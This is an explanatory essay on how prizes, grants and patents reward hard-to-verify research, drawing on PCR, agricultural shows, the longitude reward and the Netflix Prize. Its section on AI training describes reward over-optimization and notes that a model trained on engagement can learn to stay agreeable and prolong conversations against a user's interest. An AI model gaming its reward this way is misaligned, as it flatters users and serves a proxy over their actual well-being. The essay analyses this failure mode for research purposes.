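# What scientific prizes, inducement contests and research funders show about rewarding hard-to-verify contributions

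## What makes a contribution hard to reward?

Governments, foundations and companies pay for research and invention through grants, patents, prizes and a few rarer arrangements. Each arrangement needs an evaluator, meaning the person, panel, rule or AI model that decides the reward. Work is easy to evaluate when it has a single author and quickly benefits an identifiable customer. Much valuable research is not like that. Prize committees, contest organisers and research funders have had to judge such work since at least 1714, when the British government offered a reward for a method of finding longitude at sea. People who train AI systems now face a similar difficulty, because those systems have begun to take on long tasks whose effects appear late.

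### A bacterium from Yellowstone

In 1966 the microbiologist Thomas Brock and his undergraduate assistant Hudson Freeze collected bacteria from hot springs in Yellowstone National Park. One, which they named *Thermus aquaticus*, lived in near-boiling water. The US National Science Foundation says it funded the research with a three-year grant. Brock and Freeze had no application in mind. "We were looking for a simple system where one could do basic research," Brock recalled in UW-Madison's account.

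The application came about twenty years later. In April 1983 Kary Mullis, a chemist at the Californian biotechnology company Cetus, thought of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a way of copying a chosen stretch of DNA. Heat separates the two strands, an enzyme called a polymerase rebuilds the missing half of each, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle doubles the number of copies, so thirty perfect cycles would turn one molecule into about a billion. *The effects of business practices, licensing, and intellectual property* (Fore, Wiechers and Cook-Deegan, 2006), a history of the technique, explains that the heat also ruined the enzyme, so someone had to add more in every cycle. The Cetus team tested several heat-loving bacteria and settled on *Thermus aquaticus*, whose enzyme (Taq polymerase) survives the heating. A machine could then run the cycles. Doctors, forensic laboratories and the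 Human Genome Project came to use PCR.

Delay is the most obvious obstacle to paying Brock and Freeze what their discovery was worth. When the grant ended, it had produced little besides a new bacterium. Mullis received a Nobel Prize in 1993, ten years after his idea. Brock and Freeze waited until 2013 for a Golden Goose Award, an American honour for federally funded research that looked odd at first and later proved important. An evaluator who waits learns more about a discovery's benefits but may learn less about who produced them, because memories blur. According to the award's 2013 citation, Mullis used the Taq enzyme in 1983, but the chronology in Fore and colleagues shows that he began with an enzyme from the gut bacterium *E. coli* and that Taq came later.

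The benefit was also spread across thousands of laboratories and a very large number of patients, most of whom could not have said how PCR had helped them, let alone the hot-spring research behind it. Patents captured part of the value. Roche, the Swiss drug company, paid Cetus $300 million for the PCR rights in 1991 and had earned an estimated $2 billion in royalties by 2006. But royalties measure what laboratories paid rather than how much patients gained, and Brock had placed his cultures in a public collection open to any scientist.

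Shared authorship raises the problem of attribution, or how much credit each contributor deserves. Mullis had the idea for PCR, but a group of Cetus scientists and technicians made it reliable, and David Gelfand and Susanna Stoffel led the purification of Taq. *A Memoir of Inventing Real-Time PCR and Developing the ABI 7700* likewise stresses how many people it took to turn the idea into a practical tool. In spring 1986 Cetus gave Mullis a bonus of $10,000 and everyone else in the PCR group the customary one dollar. It is hard to say what the right split would have been. If PCR needed both Mullis and the team to succeed, each can claim all the credit, and the claims add up to more than there is to divide.

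The last obstacle, and probably the worst, is that nobody can observe a contribution's counterfactual value, the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. PCR already worked before Taq, though laboriously, so the bacterium's discovery deserves credit only for the improvement. Even that credit is uncertain. Researchers isolated a related heat-loving species in Japan a few years after the Yellowstone discovery, according to *Complete genome sequence of the thermophilic Thermus sp. CCB_US3_UF1*, and others later found *Thermus* strains in domestic hot water heaters. Cetus might well have found a suitable enzyme without Brock and Freeze's work. But *Complete Genome Sequence of Thermus aquaticus Y51MC23* notes that the discovery of life at such temperatures was controversial at the time. Later searchers may have looked because Brock and Freeze had shown there was something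 to find.

The evidence suggests that Mullis's idea for PCR was less obvious than it looked afterwards. Scientists working with Gobind Khorana at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had described a related process in the 1970s, and the chemical company DuPont went to court in 1989 arguing that PCR was therefore nothing new. The jury disagreed. Nearly fifteen years had also passed between Khorana's work and a working PCR, which would be surprising if the step had been obvious.

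### When the judgement falls, and who carries the risk

Ways of paying for research differ in whether the evaluator judges the work before anyone knows the results (ex ante) or afterwards (ex post). They also differ in who loses money if the work comes to nothing.

| Form | How it works | When someone judges | Who bears the risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Money in advance for proposed research | Ex ante, from the proposal and the applicant's record | The funder |
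| Patent | An exclusive right to sell an invention for a fixed time | Ex post, by buyers, once a patent office accepts the invention as new | The inventor and any investors |
| Inducement prize | A reward announced in advance for whoever first or best meets a stated goal | The goal ex ante, the entries on delivery | The contestants, including all the losers |
| Recognition prize | An award for work already done, such as a Nobel Prize | Ex post, often many years later | Whoever paid for the original work |
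| Advance market commitment | A binding promise to subsidise purchases of a product that does not yet exist, if it meets a set standard and buyers want it | The standard ex ante, the demand ex post | The developer |
| Retroactive funding | Payment for work after people have observed its benefits | Ex post | The researcher, or a backer who advanced the money |

Economists call grants a "push" mechanism because they pay for inputs, and patents and inducement prizes "pull" mechanisms because they pay for results. Under push funding, researchers may be paid whatever they produce (Rietzke, 2015, *Push or Pull?*), but the prospect of future grants reduces this weakness in practice. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, observe that the US National Institutes of Health does not withhold money when a project fails, but that future grants depend on past success, so a researcher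 who takes the money without doing the work will not get more. This incentive works only for success that is visible before the next application, so it would have done little to reward the eventual value of *Thermus aquaticus*.

Some pull mechanisms combine both kinds of judgement. In 1992 a group of American electric utilities offered $30 million for an energy-efficient refrigerator. Williams recounts in *Innovation inducement prizes*, a review of the economic literature, that Whirlpool won in 1993 on the technical specifications, but that most of the money depended on selling at least 250,000 units by 1997. Customers bought too few, apparently because the refrigerator was expensive, and Whirlpool never collected. A prize paid on the specifications alone would have rewarded a refrigerator that too few people bought.

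An advance market commitment applies the same double test to products such as vaccines for poor countries. In Williams's illustration, a country pays $1 per treatment and the sponsors add $15, up to a maximum number of treatments. In return, the developer accepts a cap on the later price. Several governments and the Gates Foundation launched a $1.5 billion pilot for pneumococcal vaccines in 2009, and four suppliers made offers.

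### Who knows the value and the cost?

Some payment beyond the ordinary market price is necessary because one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else, and inventors often cannot stop others from copying. A competitor who copies an invention avoids the cost of the research, so an unprotected inventor may never recover that cost. This explains why societies need some reward scheme, but not which one they should choose.

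The standard answer starts from *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright 1983), which compares patents, prizes and research contracts (where a sponsor hires a chosen researcher to do specified work). The choice among them depends on who has the information. Let *v* be the value of an invention to society and *c* the cost of producing it.

- **Everyone knows *v* and *c*.** The sponsor should pick the projects with the largest *v − c* and pay for them out of taxes, by prize or contract. A patent does worse, because its owner charges more than the cost of production and some people who would have bought at cost go without. Economists call that loss deadweight loss.
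- **The sponsor knows *v*, and only the researcher knows *c*.** With one capable researcher, Gallini and Scotchmer show, a prize equal to *v* works well. The researcher goes ahead exactly when *c* is less than *v*, which is what society would want.
- **Only researchers know *v* and *c*.** The sponsor can neither set the right prize nor choose the right contract, and patents become attractive. If a patent owner can collect a fraction *s* of the value as profit, a firm invests when *sv* is greater than *c*. Firms therefore screen out bad projects at their own expense. The price is deadweight loss, plus the loss of worthwhile projects whose cost falls between *sv* and *v*.

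Shavell and van Ypersele, in *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights*, do not accept that this last case settles the choice in favor of patents. They agree that information is a principal difficulty with government rewards, but they suggest that the government could base rewards on sales, and they conclude from their model that patents have no fundamental advantage. Practitioners seem to follow Wright's logic. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), Jason Crusan, drawing on his experience at NASA, said that fixed-price contracts work best when the agency can specify deliverables and dates, and prizes when it can state a problem but wants others to find the solution.

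The scheme leaves out cases like PCR, in which nobody knows *v* in advance. Cetus had a strong commercial incentive to estimate *v* correctly but failed to do so. Its president told the company's patent lawyer to pursue PCR only if more important work did not suffer. Colleagues largely ignored Mullis's poster at the company's scientific meeting in June 1984, and *Nature* later rejected his paper on the method as unoriginal. In 1966, neither a sponsor nor a researcher could have estimated the bacterium's value to a technique that did not yet exist. Williams reports widespread agreement that prizes and similar pull mechanisms cannot usually support basic research, because nobody can define the desired output in advance. Grants can support it because they pay researchers even when nobody, including the funder, knows what the work will be worth.

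### Proxies and Goodhart's law

An evaluator who cannot observe a contribution's value and cannot wait for it to emerge will normally use a measurable proxy, commonly citations. More than a thousand scientific papers cited the original PCR publications in 1991, but the count fell for the first time in 1992, while the technique was on its way to near-universal use. Fore and colleagues think that PCR may have become such common knowledge that authors no longer felt a need to cite it, or that newer versions may have replaced the original method.

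Nobody had tried to manipulate that count, but rewards can give people a reason to. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. If Cetus had paid its scientists per citation, they could have pressed every user of PCR to cite them, and the count would have recovered without any further experiments.

### Rewards in the training of AI systems

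Developers of AI systems also pay by results, in a sense. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, the attempt receives a numerical score called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more likely. The cycle then repeats many times. For language models, the quantity that training tries to make as large as possible is roughly

average reward − β × (distance from the original model),

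where β sets how strongly the procedure discourages the model from drifting away from its starting point.

One source of reward is human opinion. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect people's preferences between its answers and use these to train a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer. The reward model then scores the first model's output during training. Lambert calls this score "at best a proxy objective", and optimizing too strongly for it produces what the field calls over-optimization, which is close to Goodhart's law. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, gives the example of a user's long-term well-being, which is slow and difficult to measure. Developers therefore substitute signals such as engagement, and the model can learn to stay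 agreeable and keep the conversation going when the user would be better off stopping.

The other source is a program. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, contrasts training against a learned judge with training against a unit test, an exact-match check or a similar calculation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as areas where such checks are possible. The strongest check is a proof assistant, software that verifies each logical step of a formal proof, so a persuasive but wrong proof does not pass. Even so, code can pass its tests and still be faulty, and a correct formal proof may prove a statement that does not quite match the intended question.

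Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, rank eight kinds of check by how sound they are and how hard they are to pass with a wrong answer. Proof assistants come first, then executable tests, then physical experiments and simulators. Human expert judgement, on which most prize committees rely, comes sixth, and a model's opinion of its own work comes last. Much research by AI systems relies on checks in the lower half of this ranking, often because of the subject matter rather than poor engineering. If an AI system designs a clinical trial, for instance, nobody can check its prediction against the outcome until the trial has been run.

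Long tasks are harder to reward, even when the final result can be checked. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a software-engineering set-up in which the AI system took about 64 turns per task. If the only reward comes at the end, simple methods spread it evenly across the turns, so a mistake at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of sound actions after it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, which *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) traces to Marvin Minsky's work in 1961. The mistake may also be hard to spot, because a wrong decision often seems reasonable when the system makes it (*The Tasteful Agent*, 2026). All-or-nothing rewards can also teach the model very little. *T1* (2026), which describes a system for long computer tasks, found that most attempts at hard tasks scored zero however much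 of the task the model had completed. The team switched to rewarding each requirement the model met, which was possible only because they had written separate checks for the requirements beforehand.

Credit assignment is the same problem as attribution, but with the steps of a task instead of the members of a team. Zhang defines a step's credit by comparing the average reward after that step with the average reward after a different action from the same state. For a task inside a computer, developers can sometimes run this comparison, whereas nobody can rerun 1966 without Brock and Freeze. Developers need to restore the whole state, though, because Zhang proves that a written record of the task may not be enough to tell even whether a step helped or hurt. When a task's effects appear in the world months later, as with a research plan or a business decision, the AI developer is in much the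 same position as a prize committee.

It is unclear which lessons from three centuries of human judging carry over to evaluators of AI systems. The obstacles look similar, but mistakes may have different consequences. A committee that misjudges a discovery gives one award to the wrong person, whereas a flawed reward model repeats its error on every attempt it scores, and training moves the AI system towards outputs that the model scores too highly.

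## Do prizes bring about work that would not have been done anyway?

A prize is worth its cost only if it leads someone to do work that would otherwise have been done later or not at all. The fact that someone won is poor evidence of this. Napoleon III offered a prize for a cheap substitute for butter, and Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès won it with margarine. But Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, a survey of the history of innovation awards, points out that inventors in many countries were already looking for one. Mège-Mouriès also took out patents in France and abroad, so he had another reason to do the work.

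Failed prizes are less well recorded than successful ones, and a history compiled from winners would omit them. By 1820 the Society for the Encouragement of National Industry, founded in Paris in 1801, had offered 184,000 francs in prizes but paid out only 41.6 percent of that sum. In some cases someone had already solved the problem elsewhere, in others the judges found no worthy applicant, and in many fields nobody entered.

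Few evaluators have tried to work out what would have happened without the prize. Gök's 2013 review for the British foundation Nesta, *The impact of innovation inducement prizes*, found only a few evaluations that looked at innovation output, and these rarely examined how much of that output the prize had brought about.

Ideas to Impact, a British aid programme that began in 2014, ran thirteen prizes for work on climate adaptation, energy, water and sanitation in poorer countries. It paid £3.5 million to 79 winners and had a separate firm, Itad, evaluate the results. In *Evaluating the Results of Innovation Prizes for Development*, Gould, Brown and Stott (2020) complain that prize evaluations usually stop at the award. They want evaluators to return after the money has been paid and ask whether the prize drove innovation and contributed to development. This was hard to establish in their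 own programme, which ran its prizes in favourable settings, such as places where governments and donors were already active, so some of the progress might have happened anyway. The team compared the prizes with similar projects, but to judge value for money rather than to test whether the work would have happened without a prize. They also define an inducement prize as a reward for "actions that otherwise would not have been undertaken", which assumes that the prize brought about the work.

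### A century of farm machinery

The best attempt at an answer is *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011), which studies the shows that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held almost every year from 1839. It uses a century of the Society's records, covering 1,986 awards and 15,032 inventions that competed for prizes. The records include the losing inventions and most of the prize lists, which the Society published a year before each show.

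The Society's engineers tested reapers on working farms at harvest time and used a purpose-built instrument to measure how hard a team had to pull each plough. If no entry was good enough, the judges withheld the prize. In 1877 they withheld the gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine, and the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick won it a year later with an improved version of his entry. The prize seems to have encouraged the improvement, although McCormick had been improving reapers since 1831 and presumably had other reasons to continue.

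Brunt and colleagues sorted the inventions into twelve categories and searched the titles of British patents for the same kinds of machine. They asked whether a category attracted more entries and more patents in years when the Society had announced more prizes for it. From 1856 to 1872 the Society rotated its prizes on a fixed three-year cycle, with tillage and drainage first, then cultivation and harvesting, then machines for preparing crops and cattle food. It therefore largely could not choose to offer prizes where invention was already speeding up, and invention is unlikely to have followed the same cycle by chance.

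| What they counted | Years | Effect of doubling the prize money | Effect of one more gold medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1839–1939 | 7% more | 53% more |
| Entries | 1856–72 | About 12% more | 144% more |
| Patents | 1839–1939 | None detectable | None detectable |
| Patents | 1856–72 | Under 1% more | 16% more |
| Renewed patents | 1853–80 | None detectable | None detectable |
| Renewed patents | 1856–72 | None detectable | 23% more |

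A renewed patent is one whose owner paid £50 to keep it in force after three years, presumably because it was worth something. The gold-medal estimates are fragile. When Brunt and colleagues add prize money to the same calculations, the medal effects shrink, and only the effect on all patents in the rotation years (now 12 percent) remains statistically distinguishable from zero. The Society announced only sixteen gold medals in the whole century, so the estimates for the rotation years are probably based on only a few of them.

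The size of the cash prizes seems to have mattered little. The average prize was about a third of the sale price of a single machine, and makers complained that even winning did not cover their expenses. Doubling the number of cash prizes brought 23 percent more entries, but raising their average value did not increase entries. Brunt and colleagues think competitors mainly wanted the Society's approval, which they could advertise. The cash may not be the main draw in modern contests either. The 26 teams that competed for the $10 million X Prize for private spaceflight spent more than $100 million in total.

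Even a real rise in patents might only mean that inventors had moved from one kind of machine to another. Brunt and colleagues found no significant tendency to switch into categories with prizes among people who competed or patented repeatedly. Gold medals were also associated with more patenting among inventors who never entered the competitions, perhaps because the whole industry could learn from the prize list what farmers needed. Brunt and colleagues concluded in their 2011 paper that redirected effort could not explain the increase. *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), the journal version, accepts that it explains part of it.

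A more serious worry is that inventors may have delayed their patents. An inventor who knew that harvesting machines would come up in two years' time could hold back a finished idea and patent it in the year of the show, so patents would rise on schedule without any additional invention. Brunt and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It is most serious for the rotation years, which provide the best evidence because their timetable was fixed, since the fixed timetable also made it easy to wait. On the other hand, patent counts understate the prizes' effect because inventors patented fewer than a fifth of the machines they entered. The Society's prizes probably caused some extra invention, but how much is very uncertain.

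The Society announced most of its prizes in advance. At the Crystal Palace exhibition in London in 1851, by contrast, juries gave prizes to exhibits that already existed, so the prizes could only affect later work. *Prizes, Publicity and Patents* (Moser and Nicholas, 2013) found that US patenting in the prize-winning technologies rose by 40 percent after 1851 compared with other exhibits. The result held after adjusting for earlier trends in each technology and for the quality of the patents. A comparison with technologies that had appeared on the front page of *Scientific American* suggested that publicity was an important part of the explanation. If so, press coverage could have some of the same effect as a prize. The juries may also have picked technologies in which patenting was about to rise anyway, and adjusting for past trends cannot fully rule this out.

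### The case against prizes

Khan calls the history of innovation prizes "a cautionary tale". She used the archives of prize-giving societies in Paris and London, a sample of Britain's "great inventors", and about 20,000 entries to industrial fairs in American cities. She matched the American entries to patent records and to the census, which listed exhibitors' occupations and wealth.

Khan found that an elite education doubled the British inventors' chance of receiving a prize, while training or employment in science and technology made no significant difference. At the American fairs, the strongest predictor of a gold or silver medal was the exhibitor's personal wealth, though almost all the variation in awards remained unexplained. Khan does not know why wealth helped. Richer exhibitors may have paid for better displays or had better-known names, or their wealth may have reflected differences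 in the businesses they owned. Inventors have less reason to compete if they expect the decision to be arbitrary.

The Society of Arts in London, founded in 1754, refused prizes to patented inventions, so people with valuable ideas tended to take out patents and leave the prizes to others. *Prestige and Profit*, which matches several thousand of the Society's prizes to patent records, reports the same pattern. Up to 1782, manufacturing received 7.3 percent of the Society's awards by value, and the "polite arts", such as watercolours and music, received almost a third. Nobody tried for some of the prizes, such as the gold medal the Society offered in 1777 for a way to measure sweetness.

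Khan also compared patents and prizes in the United States, and found that patents were followed by more invention in neighbouring counties but prize-winning exhibits were not. This is hard to reconcile with the Crystal Palace result, though Khan looked at neighbouring places, while Moser and Nicholas looked at technologies.

Defenders of prizes can draw much of their reply to Khan's survey from Brunt and colleagues, who wrote before it appeared. The Agricultural Society had learned from the Society of Arts. It accepted patented machines and relied on field trials, and established manufacturers complained about the competition it created. Khan cites Samuel Sidney, a Victorian investigator who thought that even this society had failed to develop any truly significant invention. But Brunt and colleagues found that 63 percent of the important mechanical inventions in agriculture on a later economist's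 list were among the prize entries. This is limited evidence that the prizes led to those inventions, because some entries might have been invented anyway. For example, McCormick patented his first reaper in 1834, four years before the Society existed.

Another reply is that Khan's evidence on wealth and education mostly concerns whether judges chose well. A badly judged prize can still prompt work, at least until people stop trusting it. Khan herself says "the jury is still out" on whether prizes induced invention, and she accepts that they may help where markets fail, as with vaccines for tropical diseases. The evidence on both sides is fairly consistent with the idea that prizes work when judges can test the entries and fail when judges must rely on impressions. But that idea is closer to a guess than a finding, because only one society on the successful side has been studied thoroughly.

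### What happens after the award

Most scientific prizes are recognition prizes, and researchers have mainly studied what changes after the award. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) examined 11,539 topics associated with the winners of 405 prizes between 1970 and 2007. It counted a topic as prizewinning if the winner had published at least ten papers on it. It matched each prizewinning topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown in the same way over the previous ten years, measured by papers, citations and the movement of scientists.

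Ten years after the prize, the winning topics were producing 40 percent more papers than the topics they were matched with, and had gained 37 percent more newcomers and 47 percent more of the discipline's most-cited scientists. Nearly half of the newcomers were beginners. Research grants do not seem to explain the growth, at least for the 2,853 topics with money from the US National Institutes of Health, because their funding stayed flat after the prize. Growth was greatest when the prize honoured recent work. Cash made only a small difference, as it had at the agricultural shows.

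Jin and colleagues describe a statistical link and do not claim that the prizes caused the growth. Committee members know their fields well and may favour topics they can see are about to grow, before publication counts show it. About 40 percent of the winning topics did not outgrow the topics they were matched with. If prizes did cause the growth, they probably drew some work away from other topics, since a scientist who takes up one subject has less time for the rest. The comparison cannot show whether science as a whole gained.

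Winning a prize may reduce a winner's later output. The Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, goes every four years to mathematicians under forty, and its founder hoped it would encourage further achievement. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2013) compared medallists with contenders who had won other major prizes but not the Fields Medal. The comparison is reasonable because luck decided some cases. For example, many expected Oded Schramm to win, but he was born about three weeks too early to be eligible in 2002.

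Medallists and contenders both published three or four papers a year until the medal. Afterwards the medallists published 0.9 to 1.4 fewer papers a year than their earlier output and the contenders' records would predict, a fall of roughly 20 percent. Their papers were also cited less on average. About half of the fall in output came from medallists trying unfamiliar fields, where papers take longer to prepare. Trying new fields may be an excellent use of a great mathematician's time, but a count of papers cannot show whether it is.

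The result does not hold for every prize. Borjas and Doran cite a study of the John Bates Clark Medal in economics that found the opposite, with winners becoming more productive. They suspect economics committees are better at predicting who is about to do good work, which would make that medal look more effective than it is.

The evidence that prizes redirect effort is stronger than the evidence that they increase the total. A judge's mistake therefore does more harm than just honouring the wrong work. If a committee honours a weak topic, established scientists may move to it and beginners may start their careers in it. Good work elsewhere may also lose attention. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research in which papers by comparable contenders received fewer citations than expected after someone else won. An inducement prize can misdirect people before anyone has won it. If the Agricultural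 Society had offered its gold medal for the wrong machine, inventors who never entered the competition would probably have done some of the wasted work.

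## Can the winning condition be written in advance?

The sponsor of an inducement prize has to describe success before anyone has achieved it. The Royal Agricultural Society could do this fairly well, because its engineers already knew what a good plough did. Larger prizes are often for things that do not exist yet, so the sponsor may write a condition that a contestant can meet without delivering what the sponsor wanted. The British reward for finding longitude at sea is the most famous example, and people still disagree about who was at fault.

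### The longitude reward

To find their longitude, sailors needed to know the time at a reference point. The Earth turns one degree every four minutes, so if the sun is at its highest when a clock set at the home port reads four minutes past twelve, the ship is one degree west of that port. If the clock is wrong by two minutes, the calculated position is wrong by half a degree, or up to 30 geographical miles.

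In July 1714 Parliament offered rewards for a method of finding longitude at sea: £10,000 for accuracy to one degree, £15,000 for two-thirds of a degree and £20,000 for half a degree. Half of any reward was due when the Commissioners of Longitude, who judged the methods, agreed that the method could protect ships within 80 miles of the shore. The other half was due after a successful trial on a voyage to the West Indies, as Baker explains in *Finding latitude in longitude* (2014). Cambridge University Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude* highlights that the Act also called for a solution that was "practicable and useful at sea". A single excellent instrument could pass the voyage trial even if nobody could make another. Baker describes the Act's wording as potentially conflicting.

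The Commissioners did not meet as a group until 1737, when the clockmaker John Harrison had his first sea clock to show them. The clock, now called H1, had sailed to Lisbon the year before. On the way home Harrison correctly told the officers that they were 60 miles off course, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*. History Today's *Longitude* reports that the clock had reached Lisbon with an error far too large to win the prize, and that nobody disclosed the error at the time. The Commissioners agreed to pay Harrison £500 towards a better clock and supported him for more than two decades while he built it.

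The result was H4, which looked like a large pocket watch. Harrison's son William took it to Jamaica in 1761. According to *Trial of H.4 to Jamaica*, H4 could gain or lose no more than 1 minute 54 seconds over 81 days to earn the top reward. Captain Cook Society's *Solving the problem of longitude* puts the error at five seconds, after applying a predetermined allowance of two and two-thirds seconds a day. Such an allowance is legitimate because a clock that loses a known amount each day is as useful as one that loses nothing. But over 81 days the allowance came to 3 minutes 36 seconds, nearly twice the permitted error, so the verdict depended on how the judges treated it.

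The judges also needed to know Jamaica's true longitude, and the reference works of the day disagreed about it. Ocean Navigator found a contemporary chart and several seamen's manuals that misplaced Port Royal by the equivalent of 32 to 60 seconds. Even if the watch kept perfect time, an error of that size could use up half the permitted margin, so the Commissioners could not yet measure the result as precisely as Parliament's condition required.

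The Commissioners, by now usually called the Board of Longitude, ruled that the trial was insufficient. In their minutes, held by Cambridge University Library, they nevertheless called the watch "an Invention of considerable Utility to the Public". They granted Harrison £2,500 under a clause that allowed smaller rewards, and ordered a second voyage.

For that voyage, to Barbados, the Board sent the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne ahead to establish the island's longitude by observing Jupiter's moons. H4 arrived in May 1764 with an error of 39.2 seconds, or 9.8 miles, according to *Longitude found*. Other accounts give slightly smaller figures, and all are well inside the 30-mile limit. According to *Second Trial of John Harrison’s H.4 to the West Indies*, Maskelyne's measurement was about 8.8 miles from the modern value, so the longitude used to judge the watch was about as inaccurate as the watch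 itself.

In February 1765 the Board accepted that H4 had kept time within the strictest limit of the 1714 Act, but it did not recommend paying the full £20,000. Harrison would receive £7,500 once he had explained how the watch worked and handed over his timekeepers. Together with the earlier £2,500, this made up half the reward. He would receive the other half once further timekeepers had passed a trial. Parliament put these terms into a new Act in May.

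Harrison explained the watch under oath that August and received the first half of the prize. The terms for the second half remained vague. In *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne*, his angry 1767 account, Harrison complained that the new Act did not state how many more watches he had to make or how the Board would test them. He waited seven months to learn the number. Eleven months after that, the Board proposed a year-long test, with ten months under Maskelyne's supervision.

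Maskelyne, by then Astronomer Royal, had already tested H4 at Greenwich for ten months. The watch gained nearly 20 seconds a day, which Harrison put down to experiments he had made on it after the disclosure. Maskelyne compared its first six weeks with true time, and each later period with the one before. He concluded that the watch could not keep longitude to within a degree on a six-week voyage. Harrison subtracted a steady gain of 16.9 seconds a day from the same readings and concluded that the watch had stayed within the Act's limits in every six-week period, except when the frost was severe or the watch was in positions it would never take at sea. The 1714 Act did not settle which calculation was right.

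Harrison finally appealed to King George III, and in 1773 Parliament awarded him £8,750. This was £1,250 less than his family thought he was owed, according to Royal Museums Greenwich. Khan is right that nobody officially won the prize, but the Board's records contradict her statement that Harrison waited 47 years for compensation and received it from a source other than the Board.

### Was Harrison cheated?

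The popular view is that the Board cheated Harrison. Dava Sobel's 1995 bestseller *Longitude* did much to spread it, but Harrison had made the argument himself. He said that Parliament had named the final test and he had passed it, and he asked why the Act had specified a test at all if the Commissioners could add others whenever they liked. He also said that before the Barbados voyage he had asked for a written assurance of payment if the watch succeeded. The Board's president, Lord Sandwich, had replied that this would be "mere Tautology".

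Harrison also accused Maskelyne of a financial interest in the rival method. In that method, a navigator measures the moon's distance from the sun or a star and works out the time from printed tables. Harrison thought it could be used on only about eleven days a month and was not accurate enough even then.

Siegel, in *Law and Longitude*, considers how a court might have ruled and concludes that the Board read the statute reasonably and was not improperly biased against Harrison's method. The statute's wording gives this view some support. Baker notes that after a trial the Commissioners were to decide whether a proposal was "Practicable, and to what Degree of Exactness", which suggests that Parliament wanted them to use their judgement. Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022) adds that to "discover" the longitude also meant to disclose the method, and that the reward was meant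 to bring secrets into the open. The essay also defends Maskelyne as an energetic astronomer who wanted more data and knew of a cheaper method.

The purpose of the reward also supports the Board's position. In 1765 the method consisted of one watch, built by Harrison, who was over seventy and preferred to keep its workings private. If he had taken £20,000 and died the next year, the Navy might have got little more than that watch for the money. Harrison replied that the published drawings were enough, that the watchmaker Thomas Mudge had told Parliament he could make such watches equally well, and that the price might fall to about £100 within a few years. Larcum Kendall, another watchmaker who had attended the disclosure, made a successful copy, which James Cook took on his second voyage in 1772.

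I think it is fairest to judge the Board's aim separately from its timing, because it was sensible to want a watch that others could copy, and the Act gave the Board the discretion to ask for one.

But if Harrison's account of Lord Sandwich's reply is accurate, the Board should have asked before the Barbados voyage, when he could still have refused or planned for it. Harrison was not a neutral witness, but the Board was still working out its procedures while it applied them to him. Baker, Dunn and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Birth of the Board of Longitude* that it became a standing body only during this dispute, largely in response to arguments about testing, disclosure, copying and self-interest.

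Parliament made the criteria stricter in 1774, after the first rule had nearly led to full payment for a watch that nobody had yet copied. The new criteria excluded watches of the kind that sailors came to use. The watchmaker Thomas Earnshaw submitted two watches, which Greenwich tested from July 1801 to November 1802. Their errors over six-month periods exceeded the new limits, and minutes at Cambridge University Library record that the Board refused his request for a sea trial. Yet Earnshaw and John Arnold were the two makers whose large-scale production put marine chronometers on ordinary ships. Falk (2014), in *Ships, Clocks &amp; Stars*, credits them with making it possible to build more than 2,000.

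Patents may have secured some of the disclosure that the Board sought by changing its terms. A patent gives inventors a reason to publish, and the longitude reward, unlike the Society of Arts' prizes, did not exclude patented inventions. Burton and Nicholas (2017), in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, collected data on the inventors of marine chronometers and found that they patented often. They argue that the prize drew in key inventors, the Board's progress payments helped to fund research, and patents encouraged disclosure. The evidence on the payments is weaker than this suggests, because an earlier version of the paper (Nicholas, 2015) found that their timing did not systematically affect entry or patenting. Patenting also rose after the Board had closed, as makers refined the chronometer.

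### Modern prizes

The Netflix Prize had a much clearer condition. In October 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own software. It measured accuracy by taking the gap between each predicted and actual rating, squaring the gaps, averaging them and taking the square root. Netflix's software scored 0.9525 on the data that decided the prize, so a winner needed 0.8572 or lower. In 2009 a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos scored 0.8567 and won.

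Netflix never put the full winning system into use. Two of its engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, wrote in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering effort. The system blended hundreds of models, and the contest rules had given the teams no reason to keep it simple. Netflix had also moved towards streaming, which let it observe what people watched instead of relying on their star ratings. The company did adopt two algorithms from the team that won an interim prize in 2007. But Netflix wanted better recommendations and had paid for better predictions of ratings, which were less closely related to good recommendations than it had supposed.

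The Google Lunar X Prize failed in a different way: anyone could have checked whether a team had won, but no team launched before the deadline. The prize promised up to $25 million to a team that landed an unmanned rover on the moon, drove it 500 metres and sent back images, according to Discover's *Should American Science Be More Like "American Idol"?*. The organisers extended the deadline several times, finally to March 2018, and the main prize went unpaid.

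The contest may still have advanced its wider aim of encouraging private lunar flight. SpaceIL, an Israeli contestant, reached the moon in April 2019 but crashed on landing, and the X Prize Foundation gave it $1 million anyway. Two other former contestants, Astrobotic and ispace, later launched landers, though their first attempts also failed. It is hard to say how much of this the prize caused, because NASA had also begun to buy private deliveries to the moon.

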